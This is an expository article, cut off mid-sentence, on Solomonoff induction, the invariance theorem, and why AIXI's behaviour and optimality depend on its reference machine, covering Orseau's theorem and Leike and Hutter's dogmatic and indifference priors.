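# Why the invariance theorem does not make AIXI independent of its universal Turing machine

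## Prediction, 1964 to 2001: why a bad machine costs only a bounded number of errors

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that combines all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter computer programs. Program length depends on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, switching languages changes the lengths by at most a constant. This difference can do only limited harm to a predictor, but the harm can last forever for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using the same kind of weights.

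### Program length and the universal prior

The theory began with Ray Solomonoff, who circulated a first report in 1960. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) set out several versions of the idea but contained few rigorous results. Given the beginning of a sequence of bits, Bayes's rule can supply a probability for the next bit, but only if every possible sequence has a prior probability. Solomonoff calculated each sequence's prior from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it.

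A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input starts with a suitable description of that machine. The universal machine chosen for measuring program length is called the *reference machine*, and it acts as the programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because very few strings have descriptions much shorter than themselves. The quantity is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached the same idea as Solomonoff in 1963 and 1964 without knowing of his work. Solomonoff reached it as a by-product of his search for a prior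 (Gács and Vitányi, 2011, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*).

Hypotheses have complexities too. A hypothesis here is a computable rule ν that gives, for each finite string x, the probability ν(x) that the sequence starts with x. (Solomonoff's full class also contains rules whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Nothing below turns on this.) K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the rule. A *universal prior* puts a positive weight on every hypothesis in the class, larger for those with shorter programs, and the standard choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). These weights add up to at most 1 provided that no valid program is the beginning of another. The *universal mixture* is the weighted average

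M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses ν, and the predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). Up to a constant factor, M(x) is also the probability that the reference machine prints something starting with x when coin tosses supply its input.

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term: M(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x) for every hypothesis ν and every string x. This property is called *dominance*, and all the results below rely on it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the predictor's provable reliability comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. Any positive weights give dominance, and the rule about short programs only determines how large the constants w(ν) are.

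### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and write K_U and K_V for the complexities they give. Then there is a constant c, which depends on U and V but not on x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof puts a compiler in front of each program. Because U is universal, there is a string r such that, for every program p, U prints on input rp whatever V prints on input p. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then rp is a program for x on U, though perhaps not the shortest, so K_U(x) ≤ |r| + K_V(x), where |r| is the length of r in bits. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives K_V(x) ≤ |r′| + K_U(x) for some other compiler r′. The constant c is the larger of the two lengths. Each length is a *compiler constant*, the number of extra bits that one machine needs to run the other's programs.

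The compiler does not depend on x, so one constant covers strings of every length. Kolmogorov, quoted by Gács and Vitányi, called complexity "almost invariant" for this reason.

Each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's prior weight. If a hypothesis has complexity k on V, its complexity on U is at most k + c, and its weight on U is at least 2^(−c) times its weight on V. Gács and Vitányi show that the same holds for whole mixtures, with M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−|r|) M_V(x) for every x. A compiler of 100 bits can therefore cut the weight of the true hypothesis by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Even a reduction this large does not ruin prediction.

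### Counting the errors

Suppose first that the sequence is computable, so some program p prints it bit by bit forever. At each step, the predictor chooses the bit with the higher probability under M.

The program p on its own contributes 2^(−|p|) to M, however many bits have appeared. So M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^(−|p|) for every n. On the other side, M(x₁…xₙ) is at most the product of the probabilities that M gave to each bit in turn. Whenever the predictor names the wrong bit, the bit that actually came had a probability of ½ or less. Each error therefore at least halves the product, and no factor exceeds 1 to make up for it. After m errors M(x₁…xₙ) is at most 2^(−m). Put the two together:

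2^(−|p|) ≤ M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ 2^(−m), and hence m ≤ |p|.

If a program p prints the infinite sequence, the predictor makes at most as many errors on it as p has bits. The shortest such program gives the best bound, though no algorithm can find it in general.

Many sequences contain noise, and there even a predictor that knows the true probabilities may go on making errors for ever. What one can ask is whether M approaches those probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that it does. Let μ be the true distribution and suppose it is computable. At each step take the square of the difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 and the probability that μ gives to it, and average over the sequences that μ generates. The sum of these averages over all steps, in the form in which Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states the theorem, is at most

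½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a fixed constant. An infinite sum of squares stays finite only if the squares shrink to zero, so the difference vanishes with probability 1. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in the even places and coin tosses in the odd ones. M approaches ½ on the tosses and certainty on the digits of π.

Solomonoff's theorem is about probabilities, and it leaves a gap when one counts errors. An informed predictor could have an error probability of about 1/n² at step n while M had one of about 1/n. The squared differences would have a finite sum, and yet the informed predictor would make finitely many errors on average and M infinitely many. In 2001 Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, ruled this out. Let e be the expected number of errors that the best informed predictor makes in the first n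 steps. The universal predictor's expected excess over e is then less than

H + √(4eH + H²), with H < ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1).

H is the relative entropy between μ and M, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

For a computable sequence, e is zero and the formula reduces to 2H, or about 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4 errors per bit of program. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this figure and, a few pages earlier, the halving argument, which gives one error per bit. The 1.4 figure is looser because it comes from an inequality that also covers noisy sources, whereas the halving argument relies on the sequence being deterministic.

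The "bounded number of errors" in this section's title needs qualifying when there is noise. A compiler constant of c bits can raise H by c ln 2, and the bound contains a square root in which H is multiplied by e. A worse machine can therefore raise the bound by an amount that grows as the square root of e, though the two error rates per symbol still converge. Leike proves that the square-root term disappears if the true probabilities always stay at least some margin ε away from ½. The excess is then at most H/ε, so a worse machine again adds only a fixed amount to the bound.

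One measure, log loss, stays within a constant even without such a margin. It adds −log₂ q bits each time a predictor gives probability q to the bit that occurs. Sterkenburg derives from dominance that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν by at most −log₂ w(ν). This holds on every sequence, whatever its source. Changing the reference machine therefore changes the mixture's total log loss by at most the compiler constant.

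### A compiler constant of 100 bits

Suppose a 300-bit program prints a certain sequence on machine U, and machine V needs a 100-bit compiler to run U's programs. The predictor based on U makes at most 300 errors on that sequence, and the one based on V makes at most 400, however long the sequence is.

These are upper limits, but a badly chosen machine can cause all hundred errors. For a given computable sequence, one such machine V works as follows. If the input starts with 100 zeros, V runs the rest as U would. If the first 1 comes earlier, at position k, V prints the first k − 1 bits of the sequence correctly, then the wrong bit, then zeros forever. When the input is coin tosses, the wrong bit is more probable than the right one at each of the first 100 steps, so the predictor errs 100 times in a row. By then every misleading program has printed a wrong bit, and only U's programs are left.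 Their weights are all smaller by the same factor of 2^100, which cancels in the ratio M(x1)/M(x), so the predictors based on U and V agree exactly from the 101st symbol on.

In a noisy setting, a bad machine can lengthen the wait before a predictor makes a profit. Hutter analyzes a betting game with two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other the reverse. A dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule. The player stakes $3 a round and gets $5 back for a correct guess, so they make money if fewer than two guesses in five are wrong. A player who knows the rule is wrong one time in three. A player who relies on the universal predictor can expect to be in profit after about 330 ln 2 · K(μ) rounds at the latest, or about 229 rounds per bit of complexity. A compiler constant of 100 bits adds a one-time delay of roughly 23,000 rounds to that estimate.

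The constant's effect fades because the predictor can test every hypothesis against each new symbol, whatever it guessed. It then reweights the hypotheses according to the probability each had assigned to that symbol. A rival that treats the sequence as fair coin tosses loses half its weight relative to the true deterministic hypothesis at every step, so a head start of 2^100 disappears after 100 symbols. A wrong guess doesn't prevent the next symbol from appearing or change what it will be.

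### Two limits

The constant can be arbitrarily large. If the example used a million zeros instead of 100, the predictor would be wrong a million times before it recovered. Leike concludes that no finite-time guarantee can be independent of the machine, even though the predictor succeeds in the long run with terrible choices of machine. The bound also limits only how many errors occur, not when they occur. On a computable sequence, the probability that M assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, so nobody can calculate a time after which the predictor is safe from further errors.

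Sterkenburg points out that a sequence's complexities per symbol on two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, one can choose two machines on which its complexities differ by any amount. Anyone with a finite record of data is in the latter situation, because the sequence is already fixed. After ten zeros, a predictor on an ordinary machine will expect another zero. On a machine where "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "all zeros", the predictor may expect a one, and the invariance theorem gives no reason to prefer either machine.

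The other limit is that no algorithm computes M, so any real system has to use an approximation. Defenders of the theory answer the complaint about uncomputability by pointing to such approximations, and the complaint about the choice of machine by pointing to convergence. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that they cannot give both answers.

The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor q, we can build a sequence D by always choosing a next bit to which q gives a probability of at most ½. D is computable because q is. Yet q gives the first n bits of D a probability of at most 2^(−n), and so gives the whole of D probability zero. A second approximation q′ fails in the same way on a sequence of its own, but it may well give D a positive probability. The two then disagree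 about which sequences have probability zero, so the theorem that priors converge no longer applies. Neth adds a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that in such a case q′ must give positive probability to the event that shared evidence drives the two predictors towards maximal disagreement.

This removes the guarantee of convergence, but two sensible approximations may still converge. Two computable mixtures over the same class of hypotheses do converge, whatever positive weights they use. That class, however, has to leave out some computable sequences. Hutter proved in 2003 that no predictor whose probabilities an algorithm can compute to any desired accuracy dominates all computable distributions. Somebody must therefore decide which patterns to exclude, a decision that a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary. One could reply that the approximation is only a tool for reporting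 the probabilities of the true, uncomputable M, but Neth doubts that a physical system can hold a prior it cannot compute.

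## AIXI, 2000 to 2013: what is lost when the predictor also acts

An agent's actions, unlike a predictor's guesses, affect what it sees next and therefore which of its hypotheses it can test. In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff's mixture with decision theory to define an agent, now known as AIXI, that learns and acts at the same time.

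### The agent and its environment

At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The *history* h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the next action for each history, and an *environment* ν is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next percept for each history and action. Leike gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors, observes through cameras and gets its reward from a human supervisor.

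Rewards that go on forever can add up to infinity. A discount function therefore gives each step t a weight γ_t, chosen so that all the weights have a finite sum. Let Γ_t be the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The *value* of policy π in environment ν after history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …],

where E is the expected value when π acts in ν from that point on. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. V*(ν, h) stands for the highest value that any policy can reach.

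The *effective horizon* is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the remaining discount weight, say 99% of it. Under geometric discounting, where γ_t = γ^t for a fixed γ below 1, the horizon is constant. For γ = 0.99, it is 459 steps. Under the discount γ_t = 1/t², the horizon grows with the agent's age t and is about 99t steps, so at step 1,000 the agent looks about 99,000 steps ahead.

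AIXI's hypotheses are the computable environments, with the same technical extension and the same kind of weights w(ν) as in Solomonoff induction. Let ν(e‖a) be the probability that ν answers the actions a with the percepts e. The universal mixture is then

ξ(e‖a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e‖a),

and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. To choose an action, it averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes that it will act as well as it can after each of them, and repeats this for all later steps. The calculation includes what the agent would learn on the way. AIXI therefore does explore, whenever its prior makes the information worth the price.

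### The expectation that AIXI would be optimal

In his first paper, Hutter called the theory "parameterless" and argued that the agent was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In December 2000, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, he argued that it behaves optimally in any computable environment. He restated this claim in his 2005 book, which Leike quotes: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal."

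*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) repeats the claim and defines an agent as universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task and no other program learns in significantly fewer steps of interaction. The argument was that the mixture converges to the true environment and that an agent that knows the true environment is optimal. It rested partly on an analogy with prediction, where the corresponding argument had worked. Hutter mentioned the reference machine only in passing, writing that the model "(slightly) depends" on it.

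He also saw that the analogy with prediction was incomplete. He concedes in the exposition that no active agent can have error bounds like those for prediction, and that correct forecasts do not by themselves establish correct behaviour. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still states the expectation that AIXI will learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent.

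### What AIXI learns, and what it may never learn

Fix a policy and let it run. The percepts now form a sequence like any other, and the mixture predicts them just as Solomonoff's mixture predicts bits. In Hutter's words, the actions are "pure spectators". Dominance holds as before, so if μ is the true environment, then for every policy π

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability 1, as the history grows under π. This is *on-policy convergence*. It holds for AIXI's own policy and for every universal prior, so AIXI ends up with a correct estimate of how well it is going to do.

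The result does not compare π with other policies. Another policy may have a much higher value than π in μ but a lower value in ξ. AIXI then has no reason to follow that policy and may never learn how good it is.

Bayes's rule shows why time alone does not help. After history h, the weight of an environment ν is w(ν|h) = w(ν) ν(e‖a)/ξ(e‖a). For two environments ν₁ and ν₂ the mixture cancels, which leaves

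w(ν₁|h)/w(ν₂|h) = [w(ν₁)/w(ν₂)] · [ν₁(e‖a)/ν₂(e‖a)].

Suppose two environments respond identically to every action the agent has taken and differ only in how they respond to one it has not taken. Both give the history the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however many steps have passed. A predictor can have tied hypotheses too, but if they disagree about symbol 500, the predictor will eventually see that symbol and the tie will be broken. An agent may never take the action that would distinguish the two environments.

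A small example puts numbers on this. An agent has two levers and considers only two hypotheses. Lever A pays ½ at every pull under both. Lever B always pays 1 under the "generous" hypothesis and always 0 under the "stingy" one. A single pull of B would reveal which is true, and the agent could go back to A afterwards. Let p be the weight of the generous hypothesis, and let γ be 0.99, so that the next step carries 1% of the remaining weight. Pulling A forever is worth 0.5. Pulling B once and then whichever lever is better is worth

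p + (1 − p) · 0.99 · 0.5,

which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above about 0.0099.

At even odds, the agent pulls B immediately. If a different reference machine makes the generous hypothesis seven bits longer relative to the stingy one, the odds fall to 1 to 128, p falls to about 0.0078, and the agent pulls A. Pulling A gives no information about B, so p does not change and the agent keeps pulling A forever. If the generous hypothesis is true, the agent loses half of the available reward at every step. For a predictor of a computable sequence, the same seven bits would add at most seven errors to the bound.

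### Heaven and hell

In the lever example, the agent lacks information. In another example, which Leike takes from Hutter's 2005 book, the agent gets all the information it needs, but one step too late.

Suppose a Bayesian agent faces one of two environments in which only its first action matters. In the first, action A leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) and action B leads to hell (reward 0 forever). In the second, the actions are swapped. If the agent gives the first environment a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, action A is worth 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6 and action B is worth 0.4, so the agent takes A. With the weights reversed, it takes B. Reversing the weights changes the odds between the environments by a factor of 2.25, which corresponds to little more than one bit of program length.

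If A leads to heaven, the agent with the reversed weights goes to hell. Its first reward is 0, which rules out the wrong environment, and its beliefs are true from then on. It correctly predicts a reward of 0 at every later step, so on-policy convergence holds perfectly. After m steps it has lost m units of reward compared with the best policy, and no later action can recover them.

No learner, including AIXI, can do well in both environments, even by choosing at random. An agent that takes A with probability q loses (1 − q)m on average in the first environment and qm in the second, so its average loss is at least m/2 in one of them. The example shows that a small change in the prior can determine how well an agent does, but it gives no reason to prefer another kind of agent to AIXI.

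A fairer test ignores mistakes that nobody can undo and asks only whether the agent acts well from where it now stands. A policy π is *asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

along the history that π itself produces. Even an agent in hell passes this test, since all its remaining actions are equally good.

### The self-optimizing theorem

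For some classes of environments, a Bayesian agent does come arbitrarily close to the optimum in every environment. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that if some policies do this for a class, even policies that differ from step to step, then so does the Bayesian agent whose prior covers exactly that class.

The proof is short. Let π_ξ be the Bayesian policy, let π₁, π₂, … be the policies assumed to exist, and write all values after the current history h. Then

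w(μ|h) · [V*(μ) − V(π_ξ, μ)]
≤ Σ w(ν|h) · [V*(ν) − V(π_ξ, ν)]
≤ Σ w(ν|h) · [V*(ν) − V(π_t, ν)].

The first inequality holds because no term of the sum is negative. The second holds because π_ξ has the highest weighted average value of all policies. By assumption, the last line shrinks to zero. The weight of the true environment, w(μ|h), stays above some positive number with probability 1, so V*(μ) − V(π_ξ, μ) also shrinks to zero. Leike warns that the theorem has caused much confusion over which histories it refers to. The policies π_t must do well after the histories that the Bayesian agent itself produces, which may be quite unlike the histories that the policies π_t would have produced.

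The main application is to *ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the last observation, called the state, and the current action. "Ergodic" means that some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no action can put a state permanently out of reach. For this class, Hutter's policy π_t ignores everything before step t. It acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then takes the best actions according to those estimates. This works from whatever state the process is in at step t, because every state can still be reached.

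The agent loses reward during the random phase. If the effective horizon grows without limit, the random phase can keep getting longer while its share of the horizon shrinks to zero. Under geometric discounting the share does not vanish, and the theorem fails. The two levers, which form an ergodic process with a single state, show the difference. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1/129, the agent never pulls B. With the discount 1/t² and the same p, it pulls A for about 250 steps, until one lost reward is small compared with the possible future reward, and then tries B.

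For a finite class of ergodic processes, a bad prior does only temporary harm, as in prediction, although the harm can be much larger. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, Hutter bounds the shortfall in average reward by a constant times m^(−1/3), divided by the prior weight of the true environment. Lowering that weight by ten bits, a factor of 1,024, raises the bound by the same factor, and the agent then needs a lifetime about a billion times as long to get the same guarantee.

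None of this applies to AIXI, because the class of all computable environments contains traps. Take two environments in which action A gives reward ½ for as long as the agent keeps taking it. In the first, taking B once leads to reward 1 forever, and in the second it leads to reward 0 forever. No matter how many times the agent has taken A, a policy that soon takes B does badly in the second environment, and a policy that waits does badly in the first. Every policy falls at least ¼ short of the optimum in one of the two. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the theorem's assumption therefore fails.

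Being in an ergodic process does not help AIXI, because the theorem restricts the environments in the prior, and AIXI's prior always includes the ones with traps. When choosing between the two levers, AIXI also has to consider that pulling B might bring reward 0 forever.

### Orseau's theorem

The failure of one proof left open whether AIXI might still be asymptotically optimal. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that it is not. Orseau's journal article, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, followed in 2013. The proof below follows Leike's version.

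In one environment μ, the agent has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of ½ and changes nothing. "Explore" sends the agent down a corridor where every reward is 0, then back to the start. A corridor entered at step t is long enough to use up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discounted weight, so a policy that enters at step t has a value of at most 1/t.

Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. At the moments just before it enters, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which tends to zero. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's own estimate of that value tends to zero too. But staying forever is worth ½ in μ. Since μ is deterministic and has agreed with every percept so far, its weight is still at least the prior weight w(μ), so AIXI values staying at w(μ)/2 or more. AIXI always picks the policy it values most, so its estimate can never fall below this fixed positive number,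 which contradicts the convergence to zero. AIXI must therefore enter the corridor only finitely often, and after some step t₀ it stays for good.

Let μ′ be an environment that behaves like μ up to t₀, after which "explore" gives reward 1 at every step. It is computable, because a program for it needs only a program for μ and the number t₀. AIXI receives the same percepts in μ′ as in μ, so it takes the same actions. It keeps receiving ½ when it could receive 1, so its value is exactly ½ below the optimum at every step from t₀ on. AIXI's prior gives μ′ positive weight, but μ and μ′ assign the same probabilities to the percepts that follow AIXI's actions, so the odds between them never change. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

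Leike cites a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can be asymptotically optimal, in the strict sense used above, in all computable environments. Failing that test therefore does not count against AIXI in particular. But AIXI also fails a weaker test that some agents with added exploration pass under suitable discounting. This test requires only that the gap, averaged over all steps so far, tends to zero, and AIXI's gap stays at ½. The test itself is still open to objection, because in a class with traps, an agent that passes has to keep exploring even where exploration may ruin it. In μ, an agent that stops exploring is doing the right thing.

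The theorem holds for every universal prior, and Orseau states it for any prior that stays fixed during the interaction. A better reference machine may therefore change t₀, and with it the environment in which AIXI fails, but there will always be such an environment. The theorem establishes a fault common to all universal priors without comparing what AIXI does under any two of them, so it does not show that AIXI's behaviour depends on the machine.

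## 2015: Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can have no invariance theorem

An invariance theorem for AIXI would compare two agents in the same environment, one based on reference machine U and the other on reference machine V. It might state that, in every environment, one agent's total reward exceeds the other's by at most a constant that depends only on U and V. Or it might state that the two agents' values approach each other over time, though the difference in total reward may keep growing.

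The heaven-and-hell example defeats both promises, but only through a mistake that nobody can undo. In 2015 Leike and Hutter ruled out an invariance theorem even for environments in which every mistake is reversible. For any computable policy, they constructed a universal prior, the *dogmatic prior*, that puts most of its weight on environments giving zero reward forever after any departure from that policy. In the lecture slides *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2015) uses the example of a program that loops endlessly and does nothing.

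### The theorem and its proof

Let ξ be any universal mixture, π any computable policy and ε a number between 0 and 1. The proof below follows Leike's thesis.

For every environment ν, define a copy ρ_ν. While the agent's actions agree with π, the copy gives the same percepts as ν with the same probabilities. From the first action that departs from π, it gives reward 0 at every step. If ν is computable then so is the copy, because a program can check each action against π. Let ρ = Σ w(ν) ρ_ν be the mixture of all the copies. The dogmatic mixture is

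ξ′ = ε ξ + (1 − ε) ρ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least ε times its old weight and so all the weights stay positive. The copies are also in the class and gain the weight that the others lose, so the total does not change.

A reference machine can produce these weights. Take ε = 2^(−k), and let the new machine read k extra bits before it runs one of U's programs. If all k bits are 0, it runs the program exactly as U would. Otherwise it runs the program with the added rule that rewards are 0 forever once an action departs from π. When coin tosses supply the input, k zeros occur with probability 2^(−k), so ξ gets the weight ε and ρ gets the rest. The new machine is universal, and it needs only k extra bits to run any of U's programs as U would.

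Now suppose the agent has followed π so far, producing a history h. Every environment gives h the same probability as its copy does, so ξ, ρ and ξ′ all give h the same probability. By Bayes's rule, the posterior weight of ξ is

ε · ξ(h)/ξ′(h) = ε,

and the posterior weight of ρ is 1 − ε. These are the frozen odds of the lever example, except that they now hold between two whole mixtures. The agent does learn which environments fit its percepts, but evidence for ν is always equally good evidence for ρ_ν.

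It remains to compare the agent's options after h. Under both halves of the mixture, following π has the same value, so its value under ξ′ is

ε V(π, ξ, h) + (1 − ε) V(π, ξ, h) = V(π, ξ, h).

Departing from π is worth at most 1 under ξ and exactly 0 under ρ, which gives at most

ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε.

If V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one. The agent may plan to leave π at a later step, but at that step it faces the same comparison again.

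The 2015 paper uses slightly different weights, ½ for the copy and ε/2 for ξ. They add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows. After Bayes's rule rescales them, departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), a little less than ε. The paper also uses a single copy, made from ξ, so ξ has to belong to the class of environments. Leike's later proof avoids this requirement by copying each environment separately.

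### A bandit with two arms

The choice between two levers was a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and no pull does lasting damage. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.3 and arm B always gives 0.9. Let π be the policy that always pulls A, and let ε be 1/8.

Once the agent has learned A's reward, it values staying on A at about 0.3. It values pulling B at no more than 0.125, because seven eighths of its weight is on environments where that pull brings reward 0 forever. The agent therefore stays on A and gets 0.6 less reward at every step than B would give. A single pull of B would correct its beliefs, because the mixture ρ assigns probability zero to the resulting reward of 0.9, and ρ's weight would drop from 7/8 to zero.

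A longer horizon does not help. In the lever example, an agent with a growing horizon eventually tried the other lever, because it could lose only one reward by doing so. Here the agent believes that it will probably lose all future reward if it tries, and a longer horizon increases that loss along with the possible gain.

By contrast, a predictor's prior might give the ordinary mixture a weight of 1/8 and misleading hypotheses the other 7/8. If a program p prints the sequence, the bound on the number of errors then rises from |p| to |p| + 3, because 1/8 is 2^(−3). The increase is the same however long the sequence is.

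Something similar holds for predictors that only approximate a universal mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's mixture and tested under another machine's prior. If the compiler constant is c, the two machines' normalised prior weights differ by a factor of at most 4^c. The average-case guarantee keeps its form, with constants that depend on neither the environment nor the length of the prediction. These constants grow exponentially with c, so they can be large, but unlike the bandit agent's loss, they do not grow with time.

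The bandit agent stays on A permanently only if V(π, ξ, h) is above ε at every step. This value is an estimate under the ordinary mixture, and it may be well below the true 0.3 early on, when the agent has seen few payouts. The condition still holds if ε is small enough. While the agent pulls A, on-policy convergence brings the estimate to 0.3, so it can be below a lower threshold such as 0.2 at only finitely many steps. The estimate is still positive at each of those steps, because ξ gives some weight to an environment that reproduces the history so far and then pays 1 forever. Since there are finitely many of these positive values, they have a positive minimum, and any ε below both that minimum and 0.2 keeps the agent on A forever.

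Whether 1/8 is small enough depends on the ordinary mixture. If the mixture's estimate falls to 0.02 at some point, an ε of 1/64 is small enough, which takes 6 extra bits instead of 3. If the payouts are random and average 0.3, one can choose an ε that keeps the agent on A forever with any desired probability below 1.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, reports a simulation of this kind, in which an approximation of AIXI starts in the corner of a small grid and believes that the adjacent squares are very probably traps. It expects to lose 5 points per step forever if it enters a trap, but only 1 point per step if it waits. The grid contains no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and collected no positive reward. The thesis's standard setup is a 10 × 10 grid, 200 steps and a planning horizon of 6 steps, with results averaged over 50 runs, but Aslanides gives no separate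 figures for this experiment and omits the reward plot. A finite run with a small hypothesis class cannot confirm that the agent would wait forever; that claim rests on the proof. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, repeat the warning about bad priors but give all their simulated agents uniform priors.

### AIXI can imitate any computable policy

A corollary of the theorem is that, for any computable policy π and any margin δ > 0, there is a single universal mixture under which AIXI's value at the start is within δ of π's value in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

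The proof starts with a number of steps k so large that all later steps together carry less than a fraction δ of the discount weight. There are finitely many actions and percepts, and so finitely many histories of up to k steps. The value V(π, ξ, h) is positive after each of these histories, so some positive ε lies below all these values. The dogmatic prior with that ε makes AIXI act as π does for the first k steps, and whatever AIXI does afterwards changes its starting value by less than δ.

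If the agent has a finite lifetime, the corollary extends from computable policies to all deterministic policies, because a finite table can list all of a policy's actions. For each such policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI imitates it exactly and that policy is the only optimal one.

This rules out an invariance theorem for AIXI. In the bandit example, we can build one dogmatic machine for the policy "always pull A" and another for "always pull B", each with a small enough ε. The two AIXI agents then earn 0.3 and 0.9 per step forever. Their values stay 0.6 apart, and no constant bounds the difference in their total rewards. The compiler constant between the two machines is still finite, so the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity holds for them.

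No nontrivial bound on the starting values holds for all machines either. In a bandit where arm A gives a reward of 0 and arm B gives a reward of 1, the corollary implies that AIXI's starting value can be arbitrarily close to 0 with one machine and arbitrarily close to 1 with another.

The proof shows that such machines exist, but not how AIXI would behave with a more ordinary machine. Their existence is enough to refute a theorem about all machines, and later authors treat the matter as settled. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a universal prior under which AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour.

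### When the agent breaks out

The dogmatic prior cannot keep an agent on a policy forever if the policy's expected future reward falls to zero. Suppose arm A pays 0.3 for a thousand pulls and then 0, while arm B always pays 0.9. By the reasoning in Orseau's proof, an agent that never left A would eventually expect almost no reward from it, but would still expect at least ε · w(μ) · 0.9 from pulling B, where μ is the true environment. The agent must therefore pull B at some point, and it then learns that the prior was wrong to predict a punishment for leaving A. Before that it may receive zero reward for a long time, and a smaller ε can make the wait as long as we like.

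Prediction is another exception. Suppose the agent guesses each next bit of a computable sequence and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Leike and Hutter consider a policy that gets only every third bit right. This policy earns ⅓ on average, so with a long horizon and a small enough ε, a dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow it. AIXI then does worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right.

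An agent that looks only one step ahead does learn to predict the sequence. If π is about to guess wrong, its later successes don't count toward its estimated value, which can therefore fall below ε. Such an agent makes finitely many errors under any universal prior. Let w be the current posterior weight of the true environment. One of the two guesses earns a reward of 1 in that environment, so the guess the agent chooses has an expected reward of at least w. If that guess is wrong, the agent has seen an event to which it assigned probability at most 1 − w, and Bayes's rule raises the weight to at least w/(1 − w). Each error thus lowers 1/w by at least 1. Since 1/w never falls below 1, the agent makes at most 1/w(μ) − 1 errors.

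Even here, a bad machine weakens the agent's bound more than a pure predictor's. Three extra bits of program length make 1/w(μ) eight times as large, so the agent's bound grows roughly eightfold, while the predictor's grows by 3. Outside prediction, a short horizon doesn't solve the problem. In the bandit with payouts of 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B, an agent that looks one step ahead still expects about 0.3 from A and at most 0.125 from B, so it stays on A.

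The theorem also requires a prior that includes the punishing copies. A prior over only ergodic Markov decision processes excludes them, so the self-optimizing theorem is unaffected.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter constructed a second bad prior, for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first m bits of its input as a mask and runs the rest as a program on U. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the program. The prior treats the mask bits as fair coin tosses, so the program receives 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, whatever the agent chose. Under this *indifference prior*, the agent's actions have no effect on the probabilities of its percepts. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

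This result is weaker than the one for the dogmatic prior, because the machine has to be built for a particular m. If the agent lives longer, its actions after step m matter again.

### Intelligence scores

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on how well a policy does across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. A policy's score is

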